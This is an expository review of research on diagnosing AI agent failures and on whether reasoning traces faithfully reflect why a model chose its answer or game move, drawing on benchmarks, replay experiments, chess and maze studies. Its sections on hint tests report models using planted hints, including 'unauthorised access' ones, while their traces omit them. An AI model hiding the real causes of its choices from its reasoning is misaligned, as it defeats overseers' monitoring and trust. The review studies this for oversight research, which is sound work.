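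| How GPT-4o read the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step, stopping at the first mistake | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| By repeatedly choosing the half with the mistake | 51.7% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% |

In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. But reading everything at once came within five steps of it in 43.1% of the hand-built team's logs, which might be close enough for someone who then reads the nearby steps carefully.

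When a single agent plays a board game, any failure is that agent's, and an engine can largely identify the step where it failed by rating each move. Text adventures usually have no engine that can rate each command.

Other benchmarks require finding more than one error per record. *TRAIL* (2025) collects errors in the traces of agents that answer research questions or repair software. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), TRAIL contains 841 errors in 148 traces, or almost six per trace, and each error is annotated with its location, category and level of impact. A reader who finds one error in such a trace will probably find others, and can't assume that the first one explains the failure.

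Newer benchmarks are larger and designed to avoid relying on human judgement. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a successor to Zhang and colleagues' collection, with 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Its developers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept those that then failed, so they know which step was responsible. However, the inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

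High scores on such benchmarks can also be misleading. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always naming the last step as the decisive one would be right 67% to 96% of the time on existing collections. The same method did little better than chance on the failures whose decisive step could be confirmed by rerunning the agent.

### Replaying from a corrected step

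Rerunning the agent is a more direct test. The investigator restores the exact situation before the suspected mistake, corrects the mistake and lets the same agent continue. Canale and Soulis turned this into a benchmark in a simulated back office, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. They collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and asked 13 models to choose one step in each run and replace its action.

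An agent may also succeed on a second attempt by luck. To allow for this, the researchers restored the same situation, repeated the agent's original action and again let it continue. With five continuations of each kind, the score for a proposed correction is

repair = (share of successes after the correction) − (share of successes after the original action)

The control was necessary because the agent succeeded in 27.7% of continuations even when the researchers picked a step at random and corrected nothing. Without the subtraction, a worthless diagnosis would have received credit for all of those successes.

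Grok 4.7 had the largest gain, at 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. GPT-6 Astra gained 42.9 points and Claude Fable 5.1 gained 36.1, although the Claude models ran below their maximum reasoning effort. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons, and there were five failures that no model repaired. By this measure, models in late 2026 can often find a correction that works, which is a considerable advance on GPT-4o's attempts to name the step. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because several corrections can succeed where only one label would count as right.

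In one failed run, for example, the agent had sent a customer an inadequate email about compensation. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email at step 43, which raised the agent's successes from one in five continuations to four or five. Claude Fable 5.1 instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised successes from none to three out of five. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, which lowered them from three to none. A benchmark that labeled only step 43 as the mistake would have marked Claude's useful correction as wrong.

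The logs in this benchmark contain the agent's actions and their results but not its private reasoning, and the models still repaired many of the failures. Finding and correcting a mistake therefore doesn't necessarily require a reasoning trace, and this would also apply to mistakes made by a policy that writes nothing.

Games suit this method because a position is easy to restore exactly, the rules decide who won, and an engine can judge the corrected move immediately. Outside games, researchers have to estimate the value of each step. The method in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) treats the step with the lowest estimated reward as the mistake, which is a rough substitute for an engine's measure of move loss.

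An engine shows whether a move was a mistake, however, while a replay shows how much correcting it improves the agent's results. Suppose an agent threw away a won chess position on move 20, and the engine confirms that the correct move would have kept the win. If the agent wins three of ten games continued from the corrected position and one of ten after its original move, the correction raises its win rate by 20 percentage points. The move was a serious mistake, but this agent would usually have failed to win even without it. The opponent has to be the same in both sets of games, or part of the difference may come from its play.

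Testing the reasoning itself requires changing its text while keeping the position the same. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes as a general standard that any claim that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour should come with a rerun from the same restored state, with only that part of the history changed. The paper criticises methods that read and label finished runs without ever resuming one. One example is HORIZON, in which a language model sorted more than 3,100 runs into seven categories of failure.

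The criticism also applies to the game studies. Cui and colleagues could have restored a position in which Claude relied on an outdated fact, corrected that fact and compared the next commands with the original ones. Guo and colleagues could have done the same with the false claim about column 4. Neither group reports such a test. Jin and colleagues changed the prompt for whole sets of problems rather than sentences in a single trace.

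### Knowing the result in advance

People who read the trace of a game they know was lost are looking for a mistake, and may give too much weight to the first one they find. The game studies do little to prevent this. Jin and colleagues' readers saw only wrong answers. Guo and colleagues chose their cases from defeats and had few alternatives, since three of their four agents won no games in either the opening or the closing sample. Agents also make false statements alongside good moves, so a false statement alongside a bad move may be a coincidence.

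Agreement between readers is a partial answer. Jin and colleagues had two people label 100 outputs separately, and they agreed on 90. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected if both readers assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. Jin and colleagues report a κ of 0.86, which is high. But their sample contained about as many decomposition errors as solving errors, while solving errors make up nearly 90% of the full set. With that many in one category, two readers would often agree by chance, and 90% agreement would give a κ of only about 0.5. They also report no agreement figures for the three kinds of solving error, including the misuse of arithmetic, which is their main finding. And two readers who both know that the answer was wrong can share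 the same bias.

Experts and models agree less about which step was decisive. Zhang and colleagues' three experts voted on the cases they were uncertain about, still disagreed on some, and reached a consensus only through discussion. In Canale and Soulis's benchmark, two models chose the same step 62% of the time on average. GPT-6 Luna, given the same failures twice, chose the same step both times in only 74% of cases.

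Canale and Soulis also come closest to testing the effect of hindsight, though with models as the readers. Five models watched runs unfold without knowing how they would end, and could replace one action before it took effect. Each intervened in at least 59 of the 62 runs heading for failure, and in one to eight of 25 heading for success. Four of these models had also diagnosed the same failures afterwards, when they knew the outcome. Three did about equally well with and without hindsight. The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, repaired failures worth 45.2 points with hindsight and 30.6 without it. Most of these models could therefore see the mistakes before the result was known, at least in office work.

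Hindsight matters most for judgements such as "failed to apply its own strategy", which a reader might never make about a game the agent went on to win, and least for claims that a program can check, such as that the *Cogito* agent's piece did not complete a line of four. A fair test would mix traces from won and lost games, cut each one off before the result was clear, and ask readers to mark the errors. None of the four game studies did this.

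## Whether a written explanation matches the move

### Faithful and plausible

Blaming a lost game on a sentence in the trace assumes that the sentence helped produce the move. The text can be convincing even when that assumption is false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

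In the earlier tic-tac-toe position, O had to block at square 7 but played square 6. The trace might read, "A corner lies on more lines than an edge square." This is true and sounds like a plausible reason for the move. But if the model chose square 6 only because the prompt listed it first, the explanation is unfaithful, and correcting the model's ideas about corners would not stop it from losing the same way again.

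Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings therefore measure plausibility. A useful explanation can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model but nothing about how it works.

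Fluency is weak evidence too. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) used a classifier to look for contradictions between consecutive sentences in the traces of seven models on four benchmarks. Across the 28 model-benchmark combinations, freedom from contradiction did not correlate significantly with accuracy. Twenty-eight averages are too few to rule out a link within individual traces, but they give no reason to trust a trace because it reads smoothly.

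Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness down into three requirements, all of which a trace has to meet:

- Sound procedure: the steps follow the proper standards of reasoning, such as the laws of logic.
- Causal relevance: the answer depends on the stated reasons. If the answer stays the same when a statement is replaced by its opposite, the statement is irrelevant.
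- Completeness: the trace discloses all the relevant causes of the answer, though it need not describe every internal computation.

The requirement of sound procedure doesn't suit the study of lost games. An agent that writes "X has no threat" and plays square 6 for that reason has reasoned badly, so its trace fails that requirement. But this is the kind of trace an investigator hopes to find. It is faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which this report uses.

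Even if an operator saves every word of a reasoning trace, the trace may omit what influenced the model's move.

Barez and colleagues give an example of the harm an unfaithful trace can do. A self-driving car's vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the trace reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the trace will look for the wrong fault. Barez and colleagues also estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought reasoning treat it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 of 27.

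### Planting a hint

One way to test whether a trace is complete is to influence the answer deliberately and check whether the trace mentions the influence. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known early version, in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options of multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same place, such as B. They then checked whether the model favoured B on a new question and whether its reasoning mentioned the pattern.

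When answer options were reordered to favour one letter, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter, and their explanations never mentioned the reordering. The models wrote detailed arguments for the favoured answer even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes a test of the simplest picture of reasoning traces, in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. The test compares similar cases that differ in a biasing feature. The simple picture can't explain the results, because the feature changes the answers but appears in none of the traces.

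The same test would work in a game. Suppose a model blocks at square 7 in almost every run. A researcher then adds "A grandmaster recommends square 6" to the prompt, and the model switches to square 6, justifying the move with a remark about corners. A reader who saw only the trace would think the model chose square 6 because of the corners. Ordinary games have no planted hints, but a harness could accidentally have a similar effect, for instance through the order in which it lists the legal moves.

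In April 2025 Anthropic published results for two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers slipped hints into exam questions in several ways. Some were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system containing the answer. After checking that the models really used the hints, the researchers counted how often the traces admitted it. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* adds a pair of figures for potentially harmful prompts:

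| Type of hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 25% | 39% |
| "Unauthorised access" type | 41% | 19% |
| Potentially harmful prompts, according to The Decoder | 20% | 29% |

The last two rows probably differ because The Decoder's figures cover a wider group of hints. In both, most traces left out a known cause of the answer.

Traces that left out a hint the model had used were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, and the models disclosed hints less often on harder questions. But Anthropic points out that the models could have answered these questions without writing any reasoning. On a task that required written reasoning, they might have found it harder to leave out their real reasons.

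Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful traces with incomplete ones. A model performs many operations at once, so any account of its computation in sentences leaves things out. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other tests. They also found that a hint the trace never mentions can still change what the model writes there, and that text can then change the answer.

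This is a fair defence of the traces, but it only partly helps someone investigating a defeat. Suppose the grandmaster's recommendation led the model to write about corners, and that text led it to choose square 6. Deleting the text might well restore the correct move, which would show that the text affected the choice, but the investigator would still not know why the model wrote it.

Readers can't be expected to notice when an explanation leaves out a fact the model used. *Correct but Incomplete CoT Explanations* tested models on reasoning problems with a key fact added. In many cases, the models used the fact to reach the right answer but left it out of their explanations. People who inspected these explanations found a substantial fraction of them logically sound.

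### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Another approach is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes with it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 traces per question, with an average length of four sentences, and applied four tests:

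1. Cut the trace off after each sentence and ask for the answer at once.
2. Replace one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model continue from there, and ask for the answer.
3. Replace the whole trace with rows of dots.
4. Reword the trace without changing its meaning.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and got the correct answer, 7.2%. In the corrupted trace, the 24% was changed to 20%. The model continued from there to 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the text of the trace.

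For the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the trace came before the cut or the mistake. They then measured the area above the curve. A score of 0 means that the change never affected the answer, and higher scores mean that the answer depended more on the text. These are the results for four of the eight sets:

| Questions | Score, cutting | Score, adding a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
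|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Mixed exam questions | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the algebra problems, the model's answers with the full trace and with no trace differed in more than 60% of cases. On the three easiest sets, they differed in under 10%, so the model had usually settled on its answer before it wrote anything. On the logic questions, the trace influenced the model's answers without improving them.

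Replacing the reasoning with dots did not raise accuracy, so the model wasn't simply benefiting from extra time to compute. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, which is evidence against information being hidden in the phrasing. Larger models generally depended less on their traces than smaller ones, probably because they could answer more of the questions directly. For a game agent, this suggests that the trace is least informative in positions that are easy for the model.

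Lanham and colleagues say that each test can rule out one way a trace might be unfaithful, but can't prove that the trace is faithful. If the answer changes when the text is altered, the model used the text, but it may have used other things too. If the answer stays the same, the model may have silently corrected the error introduced into the text. Barez and colleagues describe traces in which a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then continues with the correct value, 13, without mentioning the correction. In a chess game, a model could likewise write that a knight is on the wrong square and still choose its move based on the knight's actual position.

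The traces of current reasoning models are also thousands of tokens long, and the model may state the same claim in several places. Removing one copy would then have little effect even if the claim mattered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, partly because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

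### Guessing the move from its explanation

Chess allows a different kind of test, because each explanation is supposed to justify one move from a known list. If the explanation contains the reasons for that move, someone who sees it alongside the board should be able to identify the move. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, ran this test on 200 Lichess endgame puzzles with difficulty ratings from 500 to 2000.

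For the main experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose a move in each puzzle and explained it in three styles: briefly, as a calculation, and as a lesson. Parfenova then removed the move names from each explanation and gave the remaining text and the position to a second model, the decoder, which had to guess the move. In one example, the decoder correctly guessed that GPT-4.1-mini had moved a piece from e5 to e6, although the puzzle's solution was d5 to e4.

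With another copy of GPT-4.1-mini as the decoder, the first guess was right this often:

| Style of explanation | Guess matched the move played | Guess matched the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 39.8% | 5.8% |
| Calculation | 37.9% | 5.6% |
| Lesson | 39.1% | 9.1% |

The calculations were more than three times as long as the brief explanations, but no easier to decode. GPT-4.1-mini's poor play helps explain the gap between the columns. It found the correct move in only 8% of its answers, and only about half contained a legal move. An explanation of a wrong move should point to that wrong move, which is desirable in an audit trail.

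The explanation may account for only part of the 38% to 40%. The decoder could see the board and was the same model that had chosen the move, so it might often have picked the same move without reading anything. When Parfenova used other models as decoders, recovery of the played move fell to between 6.7% and 7.7% for Llama 3.3 70B and between 5.7% and 9.7% for Qwen3 32B. Both still guessed the played move more often than the correct one. Recovery may have fallen because these models are worse at chess, or because GPT-4.1-mini tended to favour the same moves as a decoder that it had chosen as a player.

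Parfenova ran further controls with Llama and Qwen on 50 of the puzzles. The table shows how often each guessed the played move:

| What the decoder received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Explanation only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Board and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and more heavily masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| Board and explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
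| Board and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Adding masked explanations to the board raised the success rate so little that the difference could be due to chance. Unmasked explanations raised it greatly, but mainly because they named the move. Many answers contained no usable move, and Parfenova counted these as failures. Among Llama's usable answers, the masked explanation raised the rate from 9.2% to 16.9%, which is still low. GPT-4.1-mini, the only decoder with a high score, had no board-only control, so its score can't be attributed to the explanations.

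A separate experiment shows that such text can affect a model's choice of move. Parfenova had Qwen2.5 32B rank every legal move in the 50 puzzles, with and without an explanation. In the brief condition, the correct move was among its top three in 42% of puzzles when it saw only the board, but in 26% when it also read a brief explanation of a different puzzle. With calculations from a different puzzle, the figure fell from 40% to 22%. With lessons, it fell from 36% to 30%, which could be chance. A fluent explanation of the wrong position can therefore push a model away from the right move. This is mildly encouraging for using traces to diagnose lost games, since it means that false statements in a trace can make play worse.

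Parfenova also looked at motifs, the ideas chess players use to describe endgames, such as promoting a pawn or bringing the king into play. In pawn endings, the decoder recovered the played move from 54.8% of explanations that mentioned a motif expected in that kind of ending, and from 25.9% of those that didn't. The moves were correct in 14.0% and 11.1% of cases, respectively. In rook endings, the decoder recovered the move more often when the explanation mentioned an expected motif (52.0% against 40.0%), but the move was correct less often (9.2% against 14.3%).

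Part of the advantage in pawn endings may come from the masking. The standard mask left words about promotion in 57% of a sample of explanations, and if only one pawn is close to promoting, such a word almost identifies the move. A statistical analysis that controlled for difficulty, length and other factors showed no reliable link between motifs and recovery. Still, correct chess vocabulary is not a sign that the model has calculated correctly.

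Parfenova calls recoverability a behavioural proxy for faithfulness, but it can mislead in both directions. A model that picked a move by habit and then invented a specific justification for it would score well. "Square 7 already holds a piece" could be the true cause of O's mistake in tic-tac-toe, yet a decoder couldn't use it to work out which of the other squares O chose. An investigator needs to know whether the text led to the move, and the test measures only whether the text fits it. The models were also much weaker than the current leaders, and a player that chooses illegal moves half the time may not have had coherent reasons to report.

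### Traces that need not mean what they say

All of these tests rely on the assumption that the words in a trace have roughly the same meaning for the model as for a reader. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) challenged that assumption in *Beyond Semantics*, using models small enough to control completely. They trained language models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They took the training traces from A*, a standard search algorithm, and wrote a program to check every line of the traces the trained models produced.

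A* keeps a list of squares it could explore next and always takes the one with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the number of steps from the start to square n, and h is the distance from n to the goal if there were no walls. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). The square (1, 4) is one step from the start, and the remaining distance is 1 + 1 = 2, so f is 3. The trace records this as "create 1 4 c1 c2". When the algorithm has dealt with a square, it writes a similar line beginning with "close". A line is false if, for example, it refers to a wall or closes a square that was never on the list.

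The researchers then made a second version of the training data by swapping the traces between mazes. Each maze kept its correct solution, but the search written before it belonged to an unrelated maze. They trained separate models on the two versions and compared the share of new mazes each could solve:

| Mazes used in training | Mazes used in the test | Matching traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
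| Corridors without loops | Same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors without loops | Open caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Open caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A model trained on the corridor mazes without traces solved only 10.0% of them. Traces helped a great deal, even when they came from different mazes. Models trained on matching traces outperformed those trained on swapped traces in only one of the ten combinations of training and test mazes, by 1.4 percentage points. When the models trained on swapped traces solved a maze, the accompanying trace was never valid.

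Even models trained on matching traces sometimes found a correct path through a maze after a trace with a false line, much as a game agent might make a good move after bad reasoning. Among correct solutions on familiar mazes, 97.7% of traces were valid for the corridor model and 81.1% for the random-wall model. On mazes harder than any in training, the share fell to 51.8%.

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue more generally from such findings that, because training usually rewards only the answer, nothing guarantees that the text a model writes before its answer is true or that the answer follows from it. DeepSeek drew attention to moments when R1 wrote "aha", as if it had suddenly understood something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model has no lasting internal state that such a word could report, and that writing the word only adds it to the input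 for the next step. They recommend that researchers stop calling these texts reasoning or thinking.

Kambhampati and colleagues don't deny that the text helps the model, or that researchers can study how. Their claim excludes actions with consequences outside the model, such as calls to other programs, because the meaning of these actions doesn't depend on the model. By that standard, an attempt to play on an occupied square is firmer evidence of a misread board than any sentence in the trace. The claim also excludes summaries and explanations written afterwards, but Kambhampati and colleagues regard these as rationalisations that may reveal even less.

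The maze experiments show that a trace can improve results without describing the problem, but not that the traces of chess-playing language models do this. Those models learned English before they learned to reason at length, and nobody trains them on analysis of the wrong position. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model, and obtained largely similar results, so pretraining alone doesn't remove the problem. But they changed the training data rather than individual traces, so they did not test whether a model trained on traces that match their problems relies on a particular line of its trace.

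This kind of mismatch would also be easy to detect in a game. The checking program rejected every trace about the wrong maze, and a chess program would likewise reject a trace that repeatedly described moving pieces that weren't on the board. It would be harder to detect a trace that describes the right board accurately but has no influence on the move.

### When the move needs the reasoning

METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) summarises a study that partly answers these objections. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models questions that they could answer only with a clue. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that the model had used it.

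This is compatible with Anthropic's results. A model can copy the hint "the answer is C" without working anything out, so it can easily fail to mention the hint. If it has to decode a clue over several steps, it has to keep the intermediate results somewhere, and the trace is the obvious place. Such a trace may omit or misdescribe some causes and still be informative about the work done in it.

A game move can resemble either of the two cases, depending on whether the model could have found it without writing out its reasoning. Positions that look difficult to people don't necessarily require written reasoning. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters, only on chess positions paired with their best moves. KinGPT writes no reasoning, yet it found a correct move in 84.6% of positions from puzzles with a forced checkmate in one to three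 moves. ChessGPT, a model more than 100 times larger that had trained on chess games and writing about chess, found one in 27.9%. KinGPT also did better on a range of puzzle themes than C1-4B, a model trained to reason in words about its moves, although the two were tested on different samples of puzzles.

KinGPT's training data contained more than 13 million positions, nearly all from puzzles. A version that Tang trained on about 55,000 positions from engine games found only 2.2% of the correct moves. The smaller amount of data may explain much of the difference, but the result fits the idea that a model can answer directly only where its training covered similar positions. A general-purpose language model's training data includes many standard openings and common tactics, but probably far fewer positions like those on move 30 of an unusual game.

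The objection that a trace doesn't necessarily reflect how the model chose its move therefore applies most strongly to familiar moves, such as a standard opening, an obvious recapture, or a block in tic-tac-toe. The model may well have chosen such a move before writing anything, and the reader learns little from a sentence about controlling the centre. METR's reply applies best to a long calculation in an unfamiliar position, where the model must track several moves and replies. If the model writes that a bishop will be on d5 after three moves, the bishop can't be there, and the rest of the calculation depends on it, that mistake is a good candidate for the cause of a blunder.

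The evidence from METR supports less than an investigator needs, because its monitor only had to notice that a model had used a clue. That is a much coarser task than finding the one false step in a long analysis. Many blunders also come from overlooking an opponent's reply, and a trace can show that the reply is missing but not why. A reader also cannot tell from the text alone whether the model needed the reasoning to choose a particular move. That requires an experiment, such as having the same model choose a move in the same position without writing anything first.

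## Whether the written deliberation decides the move

A reasoning trace should be most informative in an unfamiliar position, where the model has to work through several moves and replies. But a model can write out this analysis and still choose its move for simpler reasons. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using a game that probably appears less often in training data than chess or Go.

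The game is a version of four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns, where players can take any empty square, unlike in Connect Four. Each pair of the 27 models played four games, for a total of 1,404. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, return only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the 9,696 complete traces from the other 14. Most of those 14 are open-weight models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

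### Turning traces into search trees

GPT-5 read each trace and listed every move that the model explicitly considered. The list forms a search tree, with the model's candidate moves at the first level, the opponent's replies at the second, and so on. As a check, a person transcribed 140 of the traces by hand. GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly in 75.0% of them and had the right depth in 98.6%.

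The trees were shallow. The models' longest line averaged 1.78 plies, where a ply is one move by one player, so it often ended with the opponent's reply or before it. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated 4 to 6 plies for people playing the same game, but they inferred this from people's moves, not from written reasoning, so the comparison is rough.

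Models that considered more moves won more games. The number of candidate moves seems to explain this better than depth, which had no detectable relation to the win rate once Chen and colleagues controlled for the number of candidates. After a defeat, it is therefore worth checking whether the trace includes the engine's best move.

### Three rules for choosing from a tree

To find out how the models used these trees, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a move from a tree. Each rule uses h(s), a score for position s based on how close each side's pieces are to the centre and how many unblocked twos, threes and fours each side has. V(s) is the value a rule gives to position s, and s′ stands for the positions that follow s in the tree.

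- **Full tree:** V(s) = h(s) where a line ends. Before that, V(s) is the largest V(s′) if the agent is to move and the smallest V(s′) if the opponent is to move.
- **Myopic:** V(s) = h(s) for the position immediately after each candidate move. The rule ignores everything deeper.
- **Discount:** V(s) = h(s) where a line ends. Before that, V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max V(s′) if the agent is to move, with min in place of max if the opponent is to move.

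Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on deeper positions. The discount rule is the same as the myopic rule when γ is 0 and the same as the full-tree rule when γ is 1. Under all three, the probability of choosing the candidate move that leads to position sᵢ is

P(sᵢ) = exp V(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp V(sⱼ)

Suppose an agent considers moves A and B. The position scores 3 immediately after A and 1 immediately after B, but the opponent's best reply lowers these scores to −5 and 0, respectively.

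| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | −5 | 0 | B |
| Myopic | 3 | 1 | A |
| Discount | 3 − 8γ | 1 − γ | A if γ is below 2/7, B if it is above |

The two discounted values are equal when 3 − 8γ = 1 − γ, which gives γ = 2/7, or about 0.29. With these values, a myopic agent plays A about 88% of the time, while a full-tree agent plays B more than 99% of the time.

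### Which rule fits the models' moves

Chen and colleagues fitted the rules to 13 of the models, leaving out Llama 3.3 70B because it had too few usable trees. The myopic rule predicted the moves better than the full-tree rule for every model. On turns where only one of these two rules predicted the move correctly, the myopic rule did so 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model, so all of them would be expected to prefer A in the example above.

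The result could depend on the choice of h, since a score that is inaccurate for distant positions would make lookahead seem useless. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a more general set of 15 features. The myopic rule still fitted better for every model, but γ was above zero for three of them, at 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44. A γ of 0.44, the value for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, would be enough to make the agent prefer B. Some models may therefore use their deeper lines to some extent, and the 512 turns that only the full-tree rule predicted are also consistent with this.

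Ignoring deeper lines may even be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model might do so because its predicted positions become less reliable with depth, which would fit the drop in accuracy that Świechowski and colleagues measured over several moves. Lookahead can also affect a move without being written down. According to work by Jenner and colleagues, described in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the chess network Leela represents future moves internally, and these representations affect its output.

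### How an auditor could be misled

Suppose the agent in the example plays A and loses. Its trace considers both moves and both replies, but values the position after the opponent's best reply to A at 2 instead of −5. Since B is worth 0, the choice of A looks like the result of a full-tree calculation with one wrong number. An auditor with an engine would find the error, see that the correct value favours B, and naturally conclude that the agent lost because it misjudged the opponent's reply.

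If the agent follows the myopic rule, that conclusion is wrong. It played A because A looked better immediately, by 3 to 1, and it would usually have done the same with −5 in its trace. Training it to judge replies more accurately would not help in positions like this, because its fault is that it doesn't use its judgement of the reply. That fault isn't stated anywhere in the trace. Rerunning the agent with the corrected number would show that the conclusion is wrong, because the agent would keep playing A.

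This also weakens the case for blaming a blunder on a false claim about a position several moves ahead, because the move may not depend on that claim even if the rest of the written calculation does.

### Deleting parts of the trace

Fitting rules to moves shows only a correlation, so Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment on three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of a trace by its function and by the candidate move it discussed. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave the rest back to the model that wrote them and had it choose a move without further reasoning. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision. Deleting only those paragraphs changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns.

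The table shows how often each of the three models changed its move when the researchers also deleted paragraphs about the chosen move or about the rejected move with the longest analysis.

| Additional paragraphs deleted | Chosen move | Rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| All those about the move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| All except those that mention only the model's own candidate moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
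| All except those and paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The trace influences the move, since deleting everything about the chosen move often changes which move the agent plays. But restoring the shallowest paragraphs is almost enough to bring back the original move, and restoring the replies adds little. Chen and colleagues conclude that deeper lookahead has a negligible effect.

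That conclusion goes somewhat too far. A paragraph such as "This move is clearly winning" counts as shallow because it mentions only the model's own move, but it may state the result of a long calculation. If the model relied on that verdict, deleting the calculation would not change the move, even though the calculation produced the verdict. A stricter test would also delete the verdicts, or alter a deep line and let the model continue reasoning from there.

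Together, the fitted rules and the deletions still suggest that some errors are more likely than others to have caused a bad move. In this game, a false statement about a candidate move or its immediate result is a plausible cause. Before blaming a false statement three plies deep, an auditor needs to do a rerun, which should let the model write a new verdict.

### When the preferred move settles

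A false statement may also come too late to have caused the move. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent moves left, right, up or down through a 9-by-9 grid and must collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it sees the whole grid as text, but none of its earlier moves.

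Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning traces for 1,276 decisions at up to 80 points each and made the model choose an action immediately at each cut. They define commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred action never changes. Before that point, the preference changed 6.0 times on average. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the trace, so the model typically wrote about half the text after its preference had settled.

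A reader can't tell from the text when the model's preference stabilises. In the 753 decisions where the trace contained a sentence that clearly settled on the final action, the preference had almost always stabilised before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. Before the preference stabilised, 68% of sentences described the grid and 25% worked on the problem. Afterwards, 29% described the grid and 45% worked on the problem. Much of what looks like the calculation behind the move therefore comes after the model already prefers that move.

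Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that three models answering mathematics, logic and science questions committed to an answer before finishing their reasoning. The timing depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often committed after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Changing numbers in the text after that point altered far fewer answers than changing numbers before it. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning had improved the answer, so the later text had little effect even where reasoning helped.

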